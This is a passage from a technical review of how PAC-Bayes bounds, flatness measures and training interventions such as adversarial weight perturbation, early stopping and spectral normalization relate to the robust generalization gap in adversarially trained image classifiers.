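The input gradient norm is the only measure in the table that keeps a clear relation to the robust gap among networks with nearly equal cross-entropy. Networks whose loss responded more strongly to small changes in the image had smaller gaps. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They single out cross-entropy, the probability margin and the input gradient norm as reliable on all three datasets, but no flatness measure.

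### Why the studies disagree

Across the 1,344 networks in the larger study, flatter networks did better on attacked test images, as Stutz and colleagues also found, but had larger robust gaps. The average-case flatness measure, which is lower for flatter networks, has a $\tau$ of −0.42 with robust test accuracy and −0.36 with the gap. Both can be true because the collection includes sharp networks with neither robustness nor a gap.

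The target can't be the whole explanation, because average-case flatness predicts the gap well in the 19 networks from 2021. Those networks were all adversarially trained with the same architecture, and most differed from the standard recipe in one respect. Kim and colleagues varied eight settings in combination, included ordinary training and stopped half of the runs early. Leaving out the networks with high cross-entropy moves their correlation from −0.36 to −0.15, so the mix of networks explains more than half of it.

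Some of the remaining difference may come from which images were used to measure flatness. Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images, on which an overfitted network is often confidently wrong and its loss responds strongly to shifts in the weights. The same network's loss on its training images is near zero. Flatness measured on training images still correlated with lower test loss, but with more scatter.

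Estimated sharpness measures how much one gradient step of length 0.1 raises the loss, which is roughly 0.1 times the norm of the gradient. This gradient almost vanishes in a network that fits its training images nearly perfectly, so the best-fitted networks look flattest while having the largest gaps. Consistent with this, the weight gradient's norm on attacked images has a $\tau$ of −0.32 with the gap, close to the −0.22 for estimated sharpness. Kim and colleagues found that, among networks trained without early stopping and with cross-entropy at most 1.5, those with low estimated sharpness had large gaps. Early stopping removed most of this pattern.

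The table compares these choices with what the PAC-Bayes bound contains.

| | Target | Images for flatness | Loss | Weight shift | Attack rerun after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bound | Gap in robust error | Training | Error | Random | Yes |
| Loss curves, 2020 | Gap in robust accuracy | Training | Cross-entropy | Random | Yes |
| Average-case flatness, 2021 | Mainly test loss | Mainly test | Cross-entropy | Random | Yes |
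| Worst-case flatness, 2021 | Test loss | Test | Cross-entropy | Worst-case | Yes |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, 2023 | Gap in robust error | Training | Error | Random | Apparently not |
| Average-case flatness, 2023 | Gap in robust error | Training | Cross-entropy | Random | Yes |
| Estimated sharpness, 2023 | Gap in robust error | Training | Cross-entropy | Worst-case | Apparently not |

None of the measures matches the bound in every column. Kim and colleagues define PAC-Bayes flatness and estimated sharpness for a fixed set of images, then substitute attacked images for the originals. Read literally, this means the attacks are made for the original weights and reused after the weights are shifted. Studies before AWP took the same shortcut, which hid the link between flatness and the robust gap. Kim and colleagues' average-case flatness differs from the bound's flatness term mainly in using cross-entropy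 instead of the error, so the wrong sign of its correlation with the robust gap is the most direct evidence against the bound's ranking.

The bound's complexity term also contains the norm of the weights relative to the noise. PAC-Bayes flatness omits this norm, so rescaling weights between layers can change the flatness value. Kim and colleagues removed a different source of arbitrary scale by merging each batch normalization layer into the layer before it.

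The average-case measures also differ from AWP in the size of the shift. They use random shifts of up to half the length of the weights, 100 times AWP's usual radius of 0.005. Random noise at AWP's radius hardly changes the robust loss, so a correlation at $\xi=0.5$ gives little information about the perturbations AWP uses.

### What an average correlation can hide

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against judging a measure by its average correlation. A theory of generalization should predict the effect of each change to training, so the paper scores a measure by its robust error, which is its error on the change it predicts worst. If a measure always correctly predicts whether the gap grows or shrinks for 95 of 100 changes and always gets the other five wrong, its average error is 5% but its robust error is 100%.

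Researchers tested 24 generalization measures on networks with ordinary training, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They varied width, depth, learning rate and the number of training images, and compared more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. For every measure, there was some change whose effect it always predicted wrongly, so none had a better robust error than a coin flip. Most measures did well when only the number of training images changed. All of them had trouble with changes in width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large share of those settings.

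The conditional correlations of Kim and colleagues are also averages, so they don't show in which settings a measure fails. PAC-Bayes flatness has its highest $\psi$, 0.82, when only the number of attack steps changes, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Each of these comparisons has only two networks, so each inner correlation is either 1 or −1. An average of 0.82 therefore means that the measure ordered about 91% of the pairs correctly and 9% wrongly, which by itself gives a standard deviation of about 0.57. Some of the wrong orderings could be due to chance, since the design has only one network for each combination of settings.

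Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a valid bound can track the error yet fail to predict the effect of an intervention. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. A bound on its error proportional to the norm of its weights can work well because training produces small weights when the data has a wide margin. But multiplying the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger and leaves every prediction unchanged. The norm reflects how the data and the training rule interact, and it doesn't cause the error. Flatness could be related to the robust gap in the same way, so the relation among existing networks might not hold for a network trained to be flat.

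## How the terms of a bound change during adversarial training

Finished networks can differ in many ways at once. Following one network through training removes most of those differences, because the architecture, data and attack stay the same while the robust generalization gap grows. In a typical run, robust test error falls sharply when the learning rate (the size of each training step) drops. It then rises for the rest of the run while the robust training loss keeps falling, which is called robust overfitting. If a PAC-Bayes bound explains this, at least one of its terms should fall and rise with the test error.

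### A single index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, looked for one number that follows the gap. They started from a linear PAC-Bayes bound and put Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_l^2$ in each layer $l$. The noise raises the training loss by at most $\sigma_l^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H_l$, where $H_l$ is the layer's Hessian, and contributes $\|W_l\|_F^2/(2\beta\sigma_l^2)$ through the KL divergence. At the best noise level, the two contributions add up to

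$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\beta}}\ \sum_l\sqrt{\|W_l\|_F^2\ \mathrm{Tr}\,H_l}$$

The weight-curvature index multiplies each layer's squared weight norm by the trace of its Hessian, takes the square root, and sums the results over layers. A layer with squared norm 36 and trace 100 contributes 60. If doubling the layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged, the squared norm rises to 144 and the trace falls to 25, so the contribution is still 60.

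Xu and Zhang dropped the difference between the trained network's expected loss and that of its noisy copies, so the index is not itself a bound on the gap. They argued that this difference changes together with the flatness term.

When Xu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the index broadly followed the gap, especially during robust overfitting. The weight norm mattered most early in training, and the trace mattered most after the learning rate first dropped. The index also fluctuated widely, which they could not explain.

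They then used the index to adjust the learning rate after epoch 100. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 53.8% and ended at 53.0%, whereas with the standard schedule it fell from 53.0% to 46.4%. But triggering the adjustment at a threshold of 100 instead of 10 made little difference, so the exact value of the index can't have mattered much. A cyclic schedule that doesn't use the index also limited the fall to 1.2 points, though it ended lower, at 50.9%. Showing that the index itself helps would require a comparison with a schedule that lowers the learning rate similarly without using the index.

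Xu and Zhang later rewrote the paper and published it as *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2026), which replaces the index with a bound for each stage of training and follows the bound's terms separately. The learning rate couldn't appear in the index because choosing the best noise level had removed the noise from the formula, but in the new bound the noise comes from training.

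### The posterior that training produces

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of images, so repeating a run with different batches leads to different weights. Xu and Zhang take the distribution of those weights at a given step as the posterior $Q$. This is a natural choice because training could have produced any network drawn from $Q$ without artificial noise.

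They approximate $Q$ by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights saved at that stage, $g$ and $H$ the gradient and Hessian of the robust training loss there, and $\Delta=\mu-\tilde w$. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma_P^2$ centred at zero, their Theorem 4.3 gives, with high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[R(\theta)]\le\rho(\tilde w)+\underbrace{g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{\|\mu\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}{2\beta\sigma_P^2}-\frac{\ln\det\Sigma}{2\beta}}_{\text{KL divergence}}+C+r$$

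The drift terms account for the distance between the saved weights and the posterior's mean. In one dimension with gradient 2 and curvature 20, the mean is 0.1 below the saved weight. The gradient term is then −0.2 and the quadratic term is 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 lower at the mean than at the saved weight.

The variance term is this bound's version of the flatness term. Wang and colleagues gave every weight the same amount of noise, so their penalty used the plain trace of $H$. This bound weights the curvature along each direction in proportion to how much SGD fluctuates in that direction.

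The KL divergence grows when the mean moves away from zero and when the fluctuations widen. It also grows when the posterior narrows, because narrowing increases $-\ln\det\Sigma$, which has no upper limit. $C$ contains everything that doesn't depend on $Q$, and $r$ is the error of the quadratic approximation.

To find $\Sigma$, Xu and Zhang model SGD with momentum $\kappa$, which carries over a fraction of the previous step. If the learning rate $\eta$ stays constant for long enough, and the gradient noise and the Hessian share the same principal directions, the variance along direction $i$ settles at

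$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{(1+\kappa)\,\eta\,\gamma_i}{(1-\kappa)\,(2+2\kappa-\eta\lambda_i)\,\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature and $\gamma_i$ the variance of the batch gradients along that direction. The formula requires $0<\lambda_i<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, since SGD overshoots by more at every step when the curvature is higher. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets training enter sharper regions that were unstable before.

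### One direction, before and after the drop

Suppose a single direction has curvature 20 and gradient noise 1, and momentum is 0.9. Xu and Zhang set $\beta=\sqrt n$, which is about 224 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how the variance and log-determinant terms change, using invented values for the curvature and noise.

| Stage | η | λ | γ | σ² | Variance term | Log-determinant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
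| Before the drop | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 0.0528 | 0.528 | 0.007 |
| After the drop | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Curvature up tenfold | 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Noise up tenfold as well | 0.01 | 200 | 10 | 0.0053 | 0.528 | 0.012 |

The drop narrows the posterior, and the variance term falls twentyfold. The log-determinant term rises by far less, so the bound improves. Xu and Zhang explain the sudden fall in test error this way. They attribute its later rise to growing curvature, which increases the variance term again.

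But a tenfold increase in curvature only doubles the variance term in this example. By the formula above,

$$\frac12\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{(1+\kappa)\,\eta\,\gamma_i}{2\,(1-\kappa)\,(2+2\kappa-\eta\lambda_i)}$$

and the curvature has nearly cancelled out, because SGD fluctuates less in steeper directions. To undo the whole benefit of the drop by itself, the curvature would have to reach 362, within 5% of the stability limit. Otherwise the gradient noise has to grow too, as in the last row. Rising curvature can therefore undo the benefit, but in most cases the formula gives more of the work to the noise.

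The curvature matters more before the variance settles. If the curvature jumped tenfold while the variance stayed at 0.0026, the variance term would be 0.26. In steep directions, however, the variance adjusts within tens of steps, a small part of the 391 steps in a CIFAR-10 epoch with batches of 128. Settling takes many epochs only in very flat directions.

### What Xu and Zhang measured

The main experiments use a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with batches of 128. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The attack changes each pixel by up to 8/255 in ten steps.

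At each epoch, they estimate the 20 largest curvatures and their directions from 128 batches. They repeatedly multiply a trial vector by the Hessian, which automatic differentiation can do without computing the whole matrix, and the vector turns towards the direction of largest curvature. They use 30 repetitions for each direction and search for the next one at right angles to those already found. Projecting the batch gradients onto these directions gives the noise $\gamma_i$. After every change in learning rate, they track the variance step by step until it agrees with the steady-state formula to within 5% for three epochs in a row. The estimates took about 155 hours of GPU time, more than twice as long as the training.

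The measurements match much of their account. When the learning rate first drops, the inferred posterior contracts and robust test error falls. With further training at the low learning rate, the leading eigenvalues grow and robust test error rises, although robust training loss continues to fall. In ordinary training, the network reaches a very low training loss while its leading eigenvalues stay small.

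Xu and Zhang also checked whether the gradient noise and the Hessian share directions, as the formula assumes. They found good agreement within the 20 directions throughout adversarial training, with or without AWP, but worse agreement late in ordinary training.

The measurements were repeated while changing one part of the setup at a time. The results are reported as curves, so the comparisons are qualitative.

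| Change | Leading curvature | Gradient noise | Robust test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack radius raised from 2/255 to 12/255 | Higher | Higher | Worse |
| Batch size raised from 64 to 256 | Similar | Much lower | Stronger late decline |
| CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | Higher | Higher | Stronger late decline |
| SVHN instead of CIFAR-10 | Lower | Lower | Smoother after the drops |
| Extra unlabelled images | Between plain training and AWP | Between plain training and AWP | Better |

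The comparison of attack radii is weak evidence about the gap because Xu and Zhang test each network with the radius used to train it, and a stronger attack causes more errors even if nothing else changes. Training on SVHN started with a learning rate of 0.01, so the lower curvature there may not come from the data alone. The batch-size comparison is more informative because the curvature stays about the same while the noise changes.

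The general pattern, in which the variance and log-determinant terms grow along with curvature and noise, is not specific to one network or dataset. It also appeared with a wide residual network, TRADES, a low-resolution version of Imagenette and different learning-rate schedules. A single drop in the learning rate to 0.01 produced a milder rise in curvature and noise, while hundredfold drops at epochs 100 and 150 produced abrupt changes at both points.

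### Curvature under AWP

With a radius of 0.01, AWP kept the leading curvatures from growing as they did in plain adversarial training. The 20th largest eigenvalue stayed roughly constant. The generalization gap was smaller, but the robust training loss also fell less. Xu and Zhang conclude that AWP narrows the gap by suppressing the dominant curvature directions, and that too strong a penalty can be suboptimal for training.

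AWP suppresses the steepest directions because it trains against the worst weight shift. It is less certain that this suppression is what narrows the gap. In the one-dimensional example, reducing the curvature from 200 to 20 at noise level 1 lowers the sum of the two terms from 0.070 to 0.040. Reducing the noise from 10 to 1 at curvature 200 lowers it from 0.54 to 0.070. The variance term could therefore explain much of AWP's benefit only if AWP also reduced the gradient noise or if the curvature was close to its stability limit.

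The formula for the posterior also fits AWP less well than it fits plain training, because it describes steps that follow the gradient at the current weights, while AWP computes gradients at shifted weights.

Training loss falls less with AWP, so some of AWP's smaller gap comes from fitting the training images less closely. This supports the suggestion that the penalty is too strong, but Xu and Zhang do not compare AWP radii to see whether a weaker penalty would do better. They leave improving AWP's fit to future work.

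### Twenty directions out of eleven million

Xu and Zhang estimate the bound's spectral terms in only 20 of the ResNet-18's 11.2 million directions. They present these partial sums as indicators of trends rather than as values of the full bound.

The full bound would almost certainly be vacuous. With $\beta=224$, the KL divergence would have to be below 515 for its term in the bound to be under 2.3, the cross-entropy of a uniform guess over ten classes. If the posterior's variance were half the prior's in every weight, this difference in variance alone would contribute about 1.08 million to the KL divergence and add about 4,800 to the bound.

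Omitting directions can also reverse a trend. Xu and Zhang prove that the partial log-determinant changes by about the same amount as the full one if the variances in all the other directions stay nearly constant. A tenfold drop in the learning rate violates this condition. By their formula, it eventually reduces the variance about tenfold in every direction far from the stability limit. Across 11.2 million directions, this would raise the log-determinant term by about 58,000. The fall in $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ would offset this increase only if the fluctuations' average variance had started above about 2.6 times the prior's. Otherwise, the bound would rise after the learning rate drops, while the test error falls.

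The 20 steepest directions are also misleading about which term matters. With the prior variance that Xu and Zhang use, $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ in the KL divergence acts like an extra curvature of about 9 in every direction. This hardly matters where the curvature is in the hundreds, but where it is 0.1, the KL part is 90 times larger than the variance term. Xu and Zhang compared the parts of the KL divergence and found that the log-determinant dominated after the drops, but they used the same 20 directions.

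Other approximations are less serious. A single Gaussian can't describe runs that end in different regions of weight space, but Xu and Zhang extend the theorem to a mixture of Gaussians, one for each region. The experiments again use cross-entropy, which the theorem doesn't cover, but they point out that PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses could replace the theorem if extreme losses are rare enough. The quadratic approximation is harder to judge, because they don't estimate its error $r$. The variance formula also fails in directions with negative curvature, so Xu and Zhang exclude them.

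### The altered images stay fixed

Like Wang and colleagues, Xu and Zhang hold the altered images fixed when they compute the Hessian. This gives the right gradient, because a small change in the worst image has no first-order effect on the loss. But the Hessian then leaves out the curvature that arises because the worst image changes with the weights.

Their explanation of why adversarial training raises curvature relies on the part that these measurements omit. For small attacks of Euclidean size $\epsilon$, the robust loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the average norm of the input gradient. Let $q$ be the input gradient for one image, and let $J$ describe how it changes with the weights. Differentiating its norm twice along a direction $v$ in weight space gives, among other terms,

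$$\epsilon\left(\frac{\|Jv\|^2}{\|q\|}-\frac{(q\cdot Jv)^2}{\|q\|^3}\right)$$

Xu and Zhang treat the negative part as negligible and argue that the positive part grows because, in a well-fitted network, $J$ is close to a product of the weight gradient and the input gradient. But for such a product, $Jv$ points along $q$ and the two parts cancel exactly. For the attacks in their experiments, which limit the change in each pixel, their extra term includes only pixels whose gradient is exactly zero. The measured growth in curvature doesn't depend on this argument, but it remains unexplained.

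### Explaining a curve and predicting one

The example of batch size shows how hard it is to make predictions from this account. Larger batches reduce gradient noise and so narrow the posterior, as a lower learning rate does. Xu and Zhang say that this narrowing helps when the learning rate drops, because it lowers the variance term, but hurts when batches are larger, because it raises the log-determinant term.

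If only the variance and log-determinant terms are considered, narrowing the posterior lowers the bound until $\sigma_i^2$ reaches $1/(\beta\lambda_i)$, and raises it after that. In the example, this threshold is 0.00022 at curvature 20, and the variance after the drop is still 12 times larger. Doubling the batch size would halve the noise, lower the variance term by 0.013 and raise the log-determinant term by only 0.002. The bound would therefore be lower for the larger batch, but in the experiments larger batches had the stronger late decline. To predict the effect of batch size, one would have to fix $\beta$ and establish beforehand which side of the threshold most directions lie on.

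Within one run, anything that rises steadily after epoch 100 will correlate with the gap, so curvature is not the only candidate explanation. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, observed that models with better robust generalization are less certain about attacked training images, and they propose overconfidence as a possible cause of robust overfitting. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* instead emphasizes memorization, showing that a simple network can do well on unaltered images and memorize how to resist attacks on its training images, whereas a fully robust classifier needs a much more complex representation. Confidence, memorization and curvature could all increase during the same epochs, so separating their effects requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

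## What each training intervention does to the gap, and what the bounds predicted

Changing one part of training while keeping the rest fixed tests the bounds more directly than following a single run. Interpreting the result requires both training and test robustness, because the gap can shrink when training robustness falls or when test robustness rises. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and use small image datasets.

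### Adversarial and random weight perturbation

AWP lowers the worst-case version of the flatness term, so the PAC-Bayes argument predicts a smaller gap as the radius $\gamma$ grows. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tested this in 2020 with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. As predicted, the loss curve flattened and the gap shrank as $\gamma$ rose. Test robustness clearly improved for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005. At $\gamma=0.02$ the curve was flattest and the gap smallest, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

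The bound is much lower for $\gamma=0.02$ than for $\gamma=0.005$. At the radius used in training, the complexity term in the theorem of Foret and colleagues is about 42 for $\gamma=0.02$ and 49 for $\gamma=0.005$. This difference of about 7 outweighs any increase in training error, which can be at most 1. Setting $\gamma$ by minimizing the bound would therefore make it too large.

The table gives robust test accuracy in percent for plain adversarial training and for AWP. "Best" is the highest accuracy during training, and "last" is the accuracy after 200 epochs.

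| Dataset | Plain: best / last | AWP: best / last |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 / 44.49 | 59.12 / 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 / 44.44 | 55.39 / 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 / 20.82 | 30.71 / 30.28 |

(The paper gives the CIFAR-10 results twice, once with $\gamma=0.01$ and once with $\gamma=0.005$.)

On CIFAR-10, AWP's advantage over plain adversarial training at the last epoch is 10.3 points. Only 2.6 of these come from a higher peak. The other 7.7 come from avoiding the decline after the peak, which stopping plain adversarial training early would also avoid. AWP lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.6% to 82.0% at the best checkpoint, but raised it on SVHN.

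In the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained in 2021, AWP cut the robust gap from 52.1 to 11.2 points. Robust training error rose by 32.4 points and robust test error fell by 8.5, so about four-fifths of the reduction came from fitting the training images less closely.

AWP's gains persist under AutoAttack. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, AWP added 1.4 points of robust accuracy to plain adversarial training and 3.1 points to TRADES. It added only 0.5 points to RST, which trains on extra unlabelled images.

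The bound averages over random weight noise, so training with that noise should lower the flatness term most directly. The AWP paper tried noise from 0.0001 to 2 times the size of the weights. Up to 0.3, the loss curve and test robustness hardly changed. From 0.6 upwards, the curve flattened, but training robustness fell severely and test robustness also fell. Noise as large as the weights produced about the same flatness as AWP with $\gamma=0.005$, a perturbation 200 times smaller, but the network was less robust. Two networks can therefore look equally flat along random directions and still differ a good deal in test robustness.

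### Early stopping and data augmentation

A PAC-Bayes bound for a given network contains no term for training time, so early stopping can lower it only by changing the weights. The weights at epoch 100 are flatter than those at epoch 200, which implies a smaller gap. In the AWP paper's CIFAR-10 results, stopping at the best checkpoint reduces the gap from 41 points to roughly 7, because training robustness is about 24 points lower and test robustness about 10 points higher.

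Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, made early stopping the standard baseline. They found robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% just after the first drop in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. When they continued training a released ImageNet model, its robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% at the end. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of TRADES. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7%, compared with 56.6% in the original TRADES paper.

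Picking the best checkpoint by its test accuracy uses information that a real user wouldn't have, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training. With this method, a PreAct ResNet-18 reached 53.1% test accuracy, only 0.2 points below the best checkpoint.

They then compared early stopping with common remedies for overfitting. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, and an L1 penalty the sum of their absolute values. Cutout masks a random square of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The AWP paper repeated most of the comparison with the same settings for each remedy. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

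| Added to adversarial training | Rice and colleagues: best / last | AWP paper: best / last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 52.8 / 44.4 |
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3 / 53.1 | – |
| L1 penalty | 51.4 / 47.0 | 52.0 / 48.8 |
| Stronger weight decay | 53.6 / 44.8 | 51.6 / 47.4 |
| Cutout | 53.3 / 51.2 | 52.8 / 50.4 |
| Mixup | 53.7 / 50.9 | 52.9 / 49.8 |
| AWP | – | 55.4 / 54.7 |

In the early-stopping row, "last" is the checkpoint chosen with validation images. Cutout and mixup prevented much of the late decline but barely changed the peak. Of the methods in the table, only AWP clearly raised it.

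The bounds predict little about augmentation. Ten masked copies of one photograph are not ten independent draws, so $n$ stays the same, and cutout and mixup can help only by changing the weights that training finds.

### Weight decay and normalization layers

The predicted effect of weight decay depends on how the PAC-Bayes bound sets the noise. If the noise level is fixed, smaller weights lower the complexity term, but if the noise is relative to the weights, as in the AWP derivation, weight decay leaves that term unchanged.

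Rice and colleagues got their best weight decay result with a penalty ten times stronger than usual, but without early stopping that network still ended more than eight points below the early-stopped one. They report that penalties strong enough to remove robust overfitting completely regularized the network far too much, while weaker penalties let the overfitting continue.

Normalization layers help explain why a smaller norm has so little effect. Batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights before it, so shrinking those weights lowers the norm without changing the network's predictions. Shrinking them also makes the network more sensitive to weight noise of a fixed size. Rice and colleagues applied the penalty only to the weights of the linear and convolutional layers, so the normalization layers could still restore the scale of the activations.

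For these layers weight decay does something else, because it changes how far each training step turns the weights. If $\rho(cw)=\rho(w)$ for every $c>0$, then

$$\nabla\rho(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\nabla\rho(w)$$

Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate is four times as large relative to the weights. Weight decay therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate, and a static bound on the trained network doesn't include this effect.

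Even the AWP experiments don't change flatness alone. The AWP paper found that AWP produces smaller weights in the deeper layers than plain adversarial training does.

Some bounds also depend on the number of weights, $k$. In the theorem of Foret and colleagues, the complexity term grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$ at a fixed relative radius, so doubling a network's width, which gives it about four times as many weights, doubles the term. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths and found that the lowest robust test error during training kept falling as the networks grew, although robust overfitting occurred at every width. These results don't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the error falls, but someone choosing a width by the bound would choose a network that is too narrow.

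### Spectral normalization

The experiments of Farnia and colleagues from 2018 are the most direct test of a norm-based bound. Their method estimates each layer's spectral norm during training and rescales the layer whenever the norm exceeds a cap $\beta$:

$$W\ \to\ \frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|_2/\beta)}$$

They chose $\beta$ from four to six candidate values using 500 validation images. Their main networks had no batch normalization, weight decay or dropout, so the norms were not arbitrary in the way described above. A lower cap reduces the spectral complexity $\Phi$, and the bound predicts a smaller gap if the margins don't shrink as much.

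The prediction held in adversarial training. For an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 trained against the one-step fast gradient method, spectral normalization lowered robust training accuracy from 98% to 93% and raised robust test accuracy from 54% to 63%. The gap fell from 44 to 30 points. Nine of those 14 points came from better test robustness, a larger share than with AWP. Test accuracy rose by 11 points for the multi-step attack and by 4 for the attack that penalizes distance. Farnia and colleagues tried 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, and test accuracy improved in almost all of them.

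How much the bound tightened did not reliably predict how much the gap shrank. With ordinary training, spectral normalization made the margin bound about 100 times tighter for AlexNet, but accuracy stayed at 100% on training images and 79% on test images. With adversarial training, the bound became about 100,000 times tighter and the gap shrank by a third.

A separate test used random labels, which no network can learn to predict on new images. Adversarial training alone only slightly delayed the fitting of these labels. Spectral normalization made them much harder to fit, while test accuracy on true labels stayed the same or improved. This supports the idea that the cap limits what the network can memorize.

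But the cap also makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1, and the activations don't stretch their inputs, an attack of length $\epsilon$ can move the class scores by at most $\epsilon$. Spectral normalization made AlexNet more robust even when Farnia and colleagues trained it only on unaltered images. Some of the gain in test robustness may therefore come from lower sensitivity rather than better generalization. Farnia and colleagues compared accuracies at the end of training, two years before Rice and colleagues measured how much robustness disappears late in training. The gains of 9 and 11 points from spectral normalization are similar in size to what early stopping recovers, and a comparison with an early-stopped network would show how much spectral normalization adds.

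### More training data

At a fixed KL divergence, the complexity term falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Adding 500,000 images to the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 multiplies $n$ by 11 and should divide the term by about 3.3. For a ResNet-18 with AWP's usual radius, the term would drop from 49 to about 15. In the tighter inequality that Neyshabur and colleagues started from, the complexity term falls as $1/n$ when the noisy copies make no training errors, so it should shrink by a factor of 11.

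Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standardly trained classifier to the training set. The best robust test accuracy rose to 59.8%, 6.5 points above the best early-stopped network without extra data. The final accuracy averaged only 52.9% because it varied by several points between epochs, which they attribute to noise rather than robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) likewise found that robust overfitting disappeared when 500,000 such images were added.

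In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, training with extra unlabelled images reduced the gap from 52.1 points to 5.7. That is a factor of about nine, which lies between the predicted factors of 3.3 and 11 if the number of added images was similar. The predicted direction is right, but a range this wide is not a demanding test. Most of the reduction again came from higher robust training error, which rose from 10.7% to 43.2% because a network of the same size can't fit so many more images equally well.

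The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the added images. Their labels come from a classifier trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, so they aren't independent of the rest of the training set.

### Training time and algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability is a different route to generalization bounds. If replacing one training example never changes the trained network's loss on any input by more than some amount, the expected generalization gap can't exceed that amount either. Xu and Zhang cite a line of such work on adversarial training, including a study by Tian and Mao (2025), and consider these guarantees often loose and dependent on strong assumptions.

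The basic argument compares two training runs that use the same random order of examples and differ in one example. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, its gradient never exceeds $G$, and the learning rate is not too large. A step on a shared example then can't push the two runs apart. A step on the differing example can separate them by up to $2\eta G$, but it comes up only once in $n$ steps on average. After $T$ steps with learning rates $\eta_t$,

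$$\text{expected gap}\ \le\ \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

This formula, unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, explicitly includes the training time and the learning rate, so it directly predicts that early stopping shrinks the gap.

The robust loss breaks the argument, because its gradient jumps when the worst altered image changes. A step on a shared example can then separate the two runs. If the loss is still convex, the square of the separation grows by at most $4\eta_t^2G^2$ per step, which adds up to

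$$2G^2\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2}$$

in the bound on the gap. This term doesn't contain $n$. The stability argument therefore allows part of the robust gap to remain however many examples there are, whereas the PAC-Bayes complexity term goes to zero at a fixed KL divergence. The experiments with 500,000 extra images show no sign of a large remainder, although an upper bound doesn't require one.

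The formula is wrong about when the gap opens. The usual schedule has a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50, so 95% of the sum of learning rates has accumulated by epoch 100. Most of the gap should therefore exist by then, but nearly all of it appears afterwards. In the AWP paper's two smoother schedules, the gap also opened late. It passed 10 points only after about epoch 120 with a cosine schedule, when 90% of the sum had accumulated, and only after about epoch 175 with a cyclic schedule, when 97% had. The additional term for the robust loss depends on squared learning rates, so it is even more concentrated in the early epochs.

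Rice and colleagues' results on SVHN suggest the same. They started with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and robust overfitting began before any learning rate drop. In one run, the robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch, when the sum of learning rates was about 1% of the sum a CIFAR-10 run reaches by epoch 100.

Real networks are not convex, and an argument that doesn't assume convexity could give more weight to the late epochs, when curvature is higher. But each step could then multiply the separation by up to $1+\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature. At $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=20$, this is a factor of 1.2 per step, or more than $10^{30}$ over an epoch of 391 steps, so the bound would be even looser than the margin bounds.

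### Small-loss examples as a rival explanation

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit of weight perturbation without a bound. It attributes robust overfitting to training images that the network still classifies easily after the attack. The paper argues that as the network becomes more robust during training, the attack on some images becomes too weak to be useful for training, and fitting those images further does harm.

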